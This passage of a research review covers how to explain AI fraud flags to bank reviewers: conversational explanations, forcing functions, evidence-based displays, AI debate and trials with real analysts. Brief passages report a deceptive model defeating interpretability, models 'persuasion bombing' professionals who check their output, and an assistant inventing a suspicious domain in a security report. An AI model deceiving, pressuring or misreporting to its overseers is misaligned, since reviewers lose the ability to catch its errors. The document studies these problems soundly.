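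The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues discuss several objections, including that no two conversations are alike, which makes results hard to reproduce. Users have different backgrounds, and small changes in wording can change a language model's answer considerably, so two reviewers could receive quite different accounts of the same flag. Poor results are also harder to interpret than in a trial of a fixed display, where everyone in a group sees the same thing. Participants' questions help produce the explanation in a dialogue, so a poor result may come from the system, the questions or an early exchange that happened to go badly. The researchers suggest using language models to simulate users in some tests, while still measuring whether real people do better at the final task.

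A conversation also leaves no single explanation that colleagues can inspect and argue about. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end. But the summary would be another written rationale from the same model, and it could leave out an answer that misled the reviewer. A bank would do better to also keep the full exchange and the output of every lookup and every run of the model.

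The most serious objection is that the answers may be untrue. Agentic interpretability relies on a cooperative model, and the researchers accept that a deceptive model could defeat it. They consider methods that examine a model's internal workings a better fit for safety-critical work, such as checking for hidden goals. They also suggest that future work could combine the two approaches, by questioning a model while changing its internal activity and watching for contradictions between what it writes and what the changes reveal.

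Knowledge about the user is as useful for persuading as for teaching, even without deception. An assistant that has learned which facts a reviewer finds convincing can select those facts even when the flag is wrong. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* mentions research on "persuasion bombing", which found that when professionals try to validate a model's output, the model can push back and try to persuade them. Training an assistant to satisfy users could accidentally encourage this. It would be safer to reward the assistant for helping people reject its wrong answers, using past cases with known outcomes.

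The system that answers may also have little information about why a decision was made. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe systems in which several AI agents divide up a task. How these agents set priorities and reach decisions is largely hidden, and an early error can spread through the later steps. If one agent searches the account, another scores the payment and a third talks to the reviewer, the third may have only the others' final reports, in which case its explanation of why they did something would be partly guesswork.

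### People who would rather not ask

A dialogue can help only if the analyst asks questions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people's attention to explanations depended on how surprising the explanations were. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means people will probably ask least when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

People prefer not to hear the answers to some questions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had online participants act as loan officers for a private US lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's rating and whether to see an explanation of it. Some explanations covered only the borrower's finances, while others also showed how race and gender had contributed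 to the rating. The study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), planned for 2,500 participants.

About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, those with a stake in repayment were more likely to look at the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. So participants seem to have avoided learning that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory, because those who did learn it were more likely to override the AI.

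A second experiment showed that people also undervalue explanations for a reason unrelated to guilt. An AI rated a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether this employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now use it to decide whether to disregard the rating, if the gap had caused it, or take it seriously, if something else had. Yet the average amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took participants through this reasoning.

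The fraud reviewer is in the same position after hearing that the customer has bought a new phone. This fact is most useful if the reviewer also learns whether the phone was the reason for the flag. Chan's result suggests that many reviewers would feel they knew enough and stop asking. The participants were not professional lenders, and an experienced reviewer may have learned to keep asking, but the bank need not rely on that. When a reviewer enters a note about a new phone, the system could rerun the model with a known phone and show the new score unprompted. For the same reason, it should show by default any facts that reviewers have an incentive to avoid, such as a flag's dependence on the customer's nationality.

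Encouraging people to question the AI may also help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. The officers did not use an explanation dialogue, so the result supports questioning the AI but does not show how the AI should answer.

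### What security analysts ask at work

Two field studies in security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks, show what professionals ask AI systems when asking is optional. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire typed to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The largest group, 31%, was about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, for example what a suspicious line of code does. Another 22% asked for help with writing or editing text. Most conversations lasted one to three turns, and 41% of interactions were one-off.

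The analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and seldom to reach a verdict. *AI cybersecurity study*, an article from the Australian research agency CSIRO, likewise reports that they preferred to get evidence and context for their own decisions. The set-up made this more likely, because GPT-4 had no access to the firm's systems and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. GPT-4 had also not flagged the alerts, so the analysts had no AI decision to ask about.

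A more recent study gave analysts an AI that did reach a verdict. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security centre, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an assistant that looked up the relevant records for an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. In the last months of the study, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves.

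The researchers had expected analysts to correct the assistant in conversation, but on 91 of the 108 alerts nobody sent it a message after the opening request. On the other 17, the most common follow-ups were requests for raw evidence (six times) and for a different format or length (five). Analysts asked for an explanation once. One analyst had said in an interview that they would need to see how the assistant reached its conclusion to trust it more. The interface already displayed each step and the result of each lookup, so analysts could see these without asking.

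Analysts shaped the assistant's output mostly in advance, by writing their own standing instructions for the order of the investigation and the layout of the report. They used these instructions on 55 alerts, where the median similarity between the assistant's draft and the final report was 98%, compared with 70% under the original default instructions. The analysts chose when to use their own instructions, so the difference may partly reflect who used them and on which alerts. Still, if an analyst asks the same question about every case, it may be better for the assistant to always answer it in its first response.

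Evidence in the first answer seems to have mattered more than conversation. The early drafts described lookup results in words, and analysts hardly used the assistant. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not have made up. Analysts ran 1.4% of alerts through the assistant in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. Other changes in this period, including a new report layout, may have contributed. Wider use also doesn't show that decisions improved, because nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right.

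Analysts kept at least part of the draft's text on 91% of alerts but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts had this local knowledge, which the assistant lacked. They usually changed the verdict without entering a reason, which is quicker for them but provides little information to a system meant to learn what its users know.

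Crime analysts also seem to rely on their own methods more than on asking questions. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), a study of people who look for crimes by the same offender, found that they often checked the AI's suggestions against a table of offenders' behaviour that they would have used anyway. The researchers recommend building such methods into the tool. These habits give some protection against over-reliance but may weaken under pressure. In 25 interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and Horstmann, 2026), security practitioners blamed problems with language models more on human factors that lead to over-reliance, and on their own centres' poor preparation, than on the models.

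Rare questions can still be valuable. On one alert in Banstola and colleagues' study, the assistant listed a suspicious web domain that it had made up. The domain appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, but nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from. A designer can answer that question in advance by linking every name and number in a draft to its source record and marking those that have none.

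## Deciding when the explanation appears and how much it gives away

A reviewer who sees "fraud, 87%" before opening the account history may accept the flag without reading the explanation, however good it is. The bank can influence this by choosing the order in which information appears on the screen and how much of the answer to reveal.

### What each choice costs

Showing the model's answer first is quickest, but it can anchor reviewers by pulling their own judgement towards that answer. Making reviewers decide before they see the answer avoids this influence but adds a step to every payment review, which they may resent when the flag is obviously right. They may also defend their first decision against good advice.

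The explanation can appear at once, on request or after a delay. Offering it on request takes the least time and avoids the irritation that unwanted advice can cause, but the security analysts in the field studies rarely asked for explanations. A delay gives everybody time to think, but for a reviewer with 150 payments a day, waiting 30 seconds on each one adds up to 75 minutes.

A partial explanation gives a hint and leaves the reviewer to finish the reasoning. For example, the screen might point to the device log without stating what is in it. This may keep reviewers alert, but it can also withhold the fact they need to catch a mistake.

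The system can also present the case for several answers instead of only the model's. This protects the reviewer from one-sided evidence, but it takes longer to read and will annoy anyone who just wants a recommendation.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with a simulated AI in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

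Depending on the forcing design, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button, only after making their own choice, or only after waiting 30 seconds. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Each participant tried two conditions, drawn from these designs and working without AI.

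| Share of questions | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so this 19-point gain should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy was only 1 point higher, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the questions the AI got right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no basis for choosing among them.

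People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use the system, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A bank that picks a design by asking reviewers which one they prefer could end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

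Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing mainly benefited people who score high on it, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, a similar gain. Only high scorers improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for low scorers). High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while low scorers' ratings hardly differed between designs.

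### Hints, questions and confidence levels

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes. In both, an AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but full explanations worked better still.

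People can check the answer in both tasks, so a full explanation probably gave them more to check, as the highlighted paths did in the large mazes. Hiding part of an explanation makes more sense when the full version would mainly persuade people, a case these studies did not cover. De Jong (2026) adds in a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing may therefore have the least effect when the analyst is most unsure.

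Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of support for planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered 20 questions, each of them three times: alone, with the AI's answer, and with that answer plus one kind of support. The six kinds were:

- a written explanation
- highlights on the image
- confidence levels for the AI and the participant
- a request to estimate both confidence levels oneself
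- questions from the AI meant to prompt reflection
- a chart comparing the participant's past performance with the AI's

Confidence levels improved accuracy (*p* = 0.004). The reflective questions and the self-ratings did not, and people said they trusted them less and felt less comfortable with them than with a written explanation. Only 18 people used each design, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The paper is also inconsistent about some of the other designs. For example, its abstract reports a significant gain in accuracy from the performance chart, but the results give *p* = 0.092.

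### Deciding first and then seeing the AI's answer

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and decided again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by copying the AI. The odds of someone changing their first decision fell by 18% with each doubling of the time they had spent on it.

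Written explanations made people switch from their first choice more often, but didn't make them better at judging when to switch. Among people without AI experience who read the explanations, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them. As an attention test, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, on a case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and 87% of people missed it. The analysis left out participants who saw the AI's answer immediately, so it cannot show whether deciding before seeing it helped.

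Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared the timings in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either at once or on request. They requested it on 26.5% of the trials and then followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the answer but could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested the score on 12.6% of the trials and followed the AI less often on those trials, apparently because they already doubted its answer. Neither arrangement changed overall accuracy significantly.

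In the third experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% when the answer appeared at once, a difference that was not significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that later advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice. The third experiment shows the opposite pattern if all decisions are counted, including those where the AI's answer never appeared. When people decided first, decisions that went against a correct AI fell from 5.6% to 4.0% of the total, and decisions that matched a wrong AI rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. In about two-thirds of that 2.8%, the person had made the same mistake as the AI and so did not see its answer.

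The diabetes, student and face studies all recorded a first answer, so they can show how well having one protects people from bad advice:

| | Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes meals (Chen and colleagues) | 42% | 46% |
| Student outcomes (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*) | 48% | 34% |
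| Face matching (Kokje and colleagues) | 59% | 16% |

People's first answers were right about 88% of the time on the face task and about 65% on the other two. Deciding first probably protects people only to the extent that they have good grounds for their decision. A new fraud reviewer who writes down a guess may give it up as soon as the model gives a different answer.

The AI's accuracy also helps explain why the results conflict. Suppose a design adds *g* points of accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong and loses *l* points on cases where the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the design raises overall accuracy when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*. With the rough figures from the meal study (*g* = 19 and *l* = 5), forcing raises overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI as accurate as the face matcher, the same design would lower accuracy by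 about 3 points. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as at passport control.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that AI systems stop giving recommendations. Under this approach, called evaluative AI, the system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the analyst chooses which to examine and can ask for the evidence for and against each. A fraud reviewer might compare three possibilities: a thief has the card details, the customer has a new phone, or a relative is using the card. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working example for skin cancer, which shows the evidence for and against several diagnoses of an image.

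That tool measures evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a fact *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)]

Suppose a new phone appears in 60% of frauds and 5% of honest payments. Seeing one multiplies the odds of fraud by 12, which gives a weight of about +1.1 (the base-10 logarithm of 12). If delivery to the customer's home occurs in 10% of frauds and 50% of honest payments, it divides the odds by five, for a weight of about −0.7. If the two facts are independent among frauds and among honest payments, the weights add up to about +0.4, so together they multiply the odds by 2.4. But in a queue where 15% of payments are fraudulent, this raises the probability of fraud to only about 30%. A reviewer who sees that the evidence favours fraud could easily conclude that fraud is likely, so the screen should also show the base rate.

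*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared this approach with a recommendation plus explanation and with an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for each option were more accurate and over-relied less than people given recommendations, but they rejected slightly more good advice. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), they took no longer to decide. That paper's design adds a group without AI and a group that sees both recommendations and evidence. These groups are useful because doing better than with a recommendation does not prove that a display is better than no AI, or that leaving out the recommendation is what helped.

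Participants in *From Evidence to Decision* also focused more on the evidence than on their own background knowledge. This could be a drawback for analysts who have information the system lacks, such as what a customer mentioned on the phone. Two-sided evidence does not always help, either. It added nothing in Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, perhaps because people could already see the whole review.

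### Reading arguments for both sides

A more elaborate way to present two answers is to have two AI systems argue for them while a person judges. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the mixed results of early experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not fully consult. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser in a study where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates in this set-up also helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. But in the same year, Kenton and colleagues found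 that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no such extra information.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Both kinds of exchange lasted three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

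Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy ended 15.2 points higher with debate than with the adviser. The sceptics also did better with debate, by 4.7 points, but that difference was not significant. People who started with the right answer and heard an adviser argue against it kept their answer only 49% of the time.

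Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than people did after debate and better than they did after the single adviser.

The comparison favours debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time, and few organisations would use an adviser that poor. In Rahman and colleagues' breakdown, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded to a better adviser in the same way, a single adviser would match debate once it was right about 70% of the time, and do better above that. So debate looks most useful where nobody knows how far to trust the model, or where its record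 is poor. Each session took about 11 minutes, which is far too long for reviewing a queue of card payments.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person judged one case, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised accuracy substantially, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that is still only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

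Combining people's judgements worked better. When small groups voted after reading a debate, with more weight for confident members, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Across the debate and discussion experiments, 75% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all judgements. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so an organisation that used it would need another way to handle most cases. Weaker language models acting as judges did not benefit reliably from the debates, so they are poor substitutes for people when testing a debate design.

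### Matching the design to the work

Participants in these experiments used a design for one session, but analysts would use it for years. De Jong warns that people may get used to prompts for reflection and dismiss them automatically, as they do with repeated security warnings. Productivity targets leave little time for extra steps, and a competitor can offer the same tool without them. Withholding the answer may help novices learn to reason for themselves, but experts may find it tedious. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would reduce all of these problems. The bank could select those cases from its records of where the model has been wrong.

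The table below applies the findings to different kinds of work. Most of the findings come from online participants without professional experience, so an organisation should test the design in each row before adopting it.

| Working conditions | Design to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Little time, cheap errors, accurate AI | Answer, confidence and a checkable fact, all at once | Analysts accept more of the AI's mistakes |
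| Little time, some very costly errors | The same, but the analyst decides first on large payments and on types of case where the AI often errs | Unexpected errors on other cases get through |
| Enough time, costly errors, experienced analysts | Analyst decides first, then always sees the answer and its evidence, even when they agree | An extra step, and some good advice rejected |
| Enough time, analysts still learning | Analyst decides first, then sees a full explanation they can check | Slower work, and weak first answers that give little protection |
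| Several plausible answers, analysts who know the subject | Evidence for and against each, with base rates and no recommendation | More reading, and slightly more good advice rejected |
| Rare and disputed cases, very costly errors, AI of unknown reliability | Arguments for both sides, then independent votes by several analysts | Perhaps ten minutes per case for each analyst |

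## Designing a trial with real analysts

Two trials of fraud review tested explanations on professionals instead of online participants. In both, the same three analysts judged real payments to the same online merchant, with and without explanations of a model's risk score. The trials reached different conclusions, and comparing them shows how much a trial's conclusions depend on its design.

### How close to get to the real work

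Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute something that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how short it is.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simplified task. Lay people might predict a model's output from its explanation, or pick the better of two explanations.
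- Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task, or part of it, and measures whether they do it better.

Only application-grounded evaluation directly tests what a bank wants to know, but it takes the most time and money. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation. Evaluation without people can also make sense while a method is immature, or if an experiment with people would be unethical.

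Fraud research often evaluates AI systems without testing them on real analysts. *FRACTION* (2026), which describes a system for explaining suspected fraud, used the language model GPT-5.5 to score explanations for helpfulness and four other qualities. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates cases, and acknowledges that only a study with fraud analysts could show whether the agent's output improves reviews or saves time.

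High quality scores are a poor substitute for a trial with real analysts. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written rationales for forecasts of a household's electricity use. Rationales of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. Two language models, standing in for lay readers, estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the data, the feature attributions and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the rationale. People might have responded differently, but this kind of rationale, despite its high scores, did not help these models judge the forecasts.

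An evaluation with experts is application-grounded only if the experts have something to decide. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals read two explanations for each of two suspicious cryptocurrency transactions and rated them on qualities such as clarity and trust. Their ratings show which explanation they preferred, but not whether either would have helped them detect fraud.

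### Two trials at one merchant

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran their trial in three stages. Analysts saw only the data about each payment in the first stage. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. The explanations were feature attributions from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six details that most influenced the score, in red if they pointed to fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

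Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial with several changes. Half of the payments in the 2021 trial were fraudulent, while the 2024 trial kept the real rate of 15%. Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. The researchers measured losses in dollars and increased the sample to 500 payments per condition. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing details picked at random and the other listing plainly irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

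| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Dollar regret, 2024 | Time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
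| The same with random details | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| The same with irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

Dollar regret is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

In the 2021 trial, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover more than half of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues concluded that there was a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but the evidence was thin. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 51% had a *p*-value of 0.08, which is significant only at the lenient 10% threshold they had chosen. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations as statistically significant, but the 2021 paper reports that it was not.

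In the 2024 trial, the score again saved time, and this time accuracy also rose, but regret barely changed. Explanations slowed analysts by about 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter, without significantly improving any measure of their decisions. The random details did about as well as the real explanations. Analysts still felt surer with real explanations, choosing "I'm sure" over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone.

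### The task and the people

The option to escalate matters because an explanation might change how often analysts ask for help. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst always decides correctly but takes 600 seconds, and they included that time in the average time per payment. With data only, analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, which accounts for about 35 of the 79.2 seconds. With the score, they escalated 2.2%, which accounts for 13 of the 51.3 seconds. So fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved, and faster work on the payments themselves accounts for only about 6.

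The same calculation suggests that the real explanations added 4 to 11 seconds of work per payment. The rest of the slowdown came from a few extra escalations, for example 16 with SHAP against 11 with the score alone. That difference could easily be due to chance. A trial should therefore report the analyst's own time and the escalation rate separately.

The choice of cases is part of the task too. The merchant's model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves those below 500, 82% of the total, and declines those above 617. Analysts mostly see the payments in between. A trial that drew payments at random would consist mostly of easy cases that no analyst reviews, and would probably make the score look more useful than it is. Within the narrow band in between, scores of 540 and 580 mean much the same thing.

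Using the merchant's own model also exposed analysts to its real mistakes. About a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) simulated the AI instead. A simulation lets researchers decide when the AI is wrong, but the mistakes they invent may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

Three analysts is a tiny sample, but no others were available for this work. A bank with equally few reviewers can avoid wasting their time by trying out the design on trainees first. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends running a pilot study and interviewing experts before the main experiment, and registering the plan publicly so that researchers cannot pick a favourable measure afterwards. Interviews at the end are also worthwhile because they can bring out ideas that accuracy figures would not. The merchant's analysts told Amarasinghe and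 colleagues that they wanted to know how the highlighted details related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant information was easier to find.

### The share of fraud

Making half of the payments fraudulent gives researchers more frauds to study, but it can change which display looks best. In the 2021 trial, analysts who saw only the data caught 36% of frauds and blocked 16% of honest payments. With explanations, they caught fewer frauds (26% to 31%) but also blocked fewer honest payments (10% to 13%).

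If the analysts had performed at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with explanations. Explanations would have moved from second place to first, because the real queue has a larger share of honest payments, so a lower rate of false alarms improves accuracy more.

The rates themselves may also depend on the mix of cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes several ways a trial's design can change how far people follow a model. People may have limited capacity to act on warnings, so they follow a smaller share of them when there are many. They may also lose trust if they see the model make a lot of mistakes. A sample with extra frauds, or with extra errors by the AI, could trigger either reaction.

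The merchant's analysts seem to have reacted very little to the fraud rate in the sample. With data only, they approved about 74% of payments in the 2021 trial and 72% in the 2024 trial, although fraud was more than three times as common in 2021. They probably judged the payments as if they came from the usual queue. If so, their accuracy in 2021 was low partly because the sample differed from what experience had taught them to expect.

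The base rate can't explain the whole difference between the two trials. Even after the adjustment to 15% fraud, the score lowers accuracy by 5 points in the 2021 data, whereas it raised accuracy by almost 6 points in 2024. Chance is one possible reason, since the 2021 comparison used only 200 payments per condition. The analysts had also had more practice by the second trial.

### The groups to compare

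A trial of an explanation needs four conditions, because each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI's answer against data only | Whether the AI helps at all |
| Explanation against AI's answer only | The explanation's behavioural value |
| Explanation against placebo | Whether the content of the explanation matters |
| Placebo against AI's answer only | The effect of having something that looks like an explanation |

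A trial of AI explanations needs a condition in which analysts see only the AI's answer. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 trial in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen. They did much better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with neither. Because no condition showed them the predictions alone, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

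Researchers often leave out placebo explanations. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared explanations only with no explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that this comparison is flawed because nearly any explanation that is not obviously false makes users more satisfied than none. In one experiment cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), placebos also strongly increased people's agreement with an AI.

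A trial with a placebo explanation still needs a condition with no explanation. The placebo may make analysts worse at the task, so a real explanation could beat it and still be useless. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) trained people to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some saw heatmaps that highlighted visually striking parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier, and they ended up worse at predicting its decisions than people who saw no heatmap.

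The placebo should look plausible, or analysts will notice what it is. When the merchant's analysts saw random or irrelevant details, they rated the quality of their information far lower than when they saw only the score, even though the payment data and the score were still on the screen. They also felt less confident than with real explanations. They had evidently noticed that the details were useless, so the comparison was not blind. Even so, their decisions were about as good, which suggests that the real explanations contributed little.

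Lukassen and colleagues used a less conspicuous placebo, a rationale written for a different case. It raised the language models' confidence about as much as the right rationale did, and neither made them more accurate. In a trial with fraud reviewers, a swapped rationale couldn't mention a shop or an amount that contradicts the payment on the screen. The bank could swap rationales between payments from similar shops, or swap only the reasons. Deliberately showing reviewers misleading reasons in a live queue could harm customers, so placebos belong in a trial on past payments with known outcomes.

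Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. For example, a senior reviewer could write two sentences about each of a hundred payments. If neither kind of explanation helps colleagues decide, a better algorithm for feature attributions is unlikely to help.

Each of these conditions uses up cases. The merchant's trials devoted three conditions to feature attributions that looked identical on the screen. A bank with few reviewers would learn more by testing its most promising explanation against the score alone and a good placebo.

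### What each mistake costs

Besides giving both kinds of mistake the same weight, accuracy counts a $10 payment as much as a $1,000 one. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret. For a payment worth *v* dollars, the losses depend on four quantities:

- *λ* = 3 is the value of an honest customer's future business, as a multiple of this purchase. An approved honest payment is therefore worth (1 + *λ*)*v*, or 4*v*.
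- *β* = 0.5 is the probability that a wrongly blocked customer abandons the purchase and does not pay another way.
- *δ* = 0.1 is the probability that the customer leaves for good. A wrongly blocked payment therefore costs (*β* + *δλ*)*v*, or 0.8*v*.
- *α* = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud, again as a multiple of *v*. It covers the refund, the lost goods and fees, and also the risk of attracting more fraudsters or penalties from card companies.

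Regret adds up the losses and divides them by the revenue from perfect decisions:

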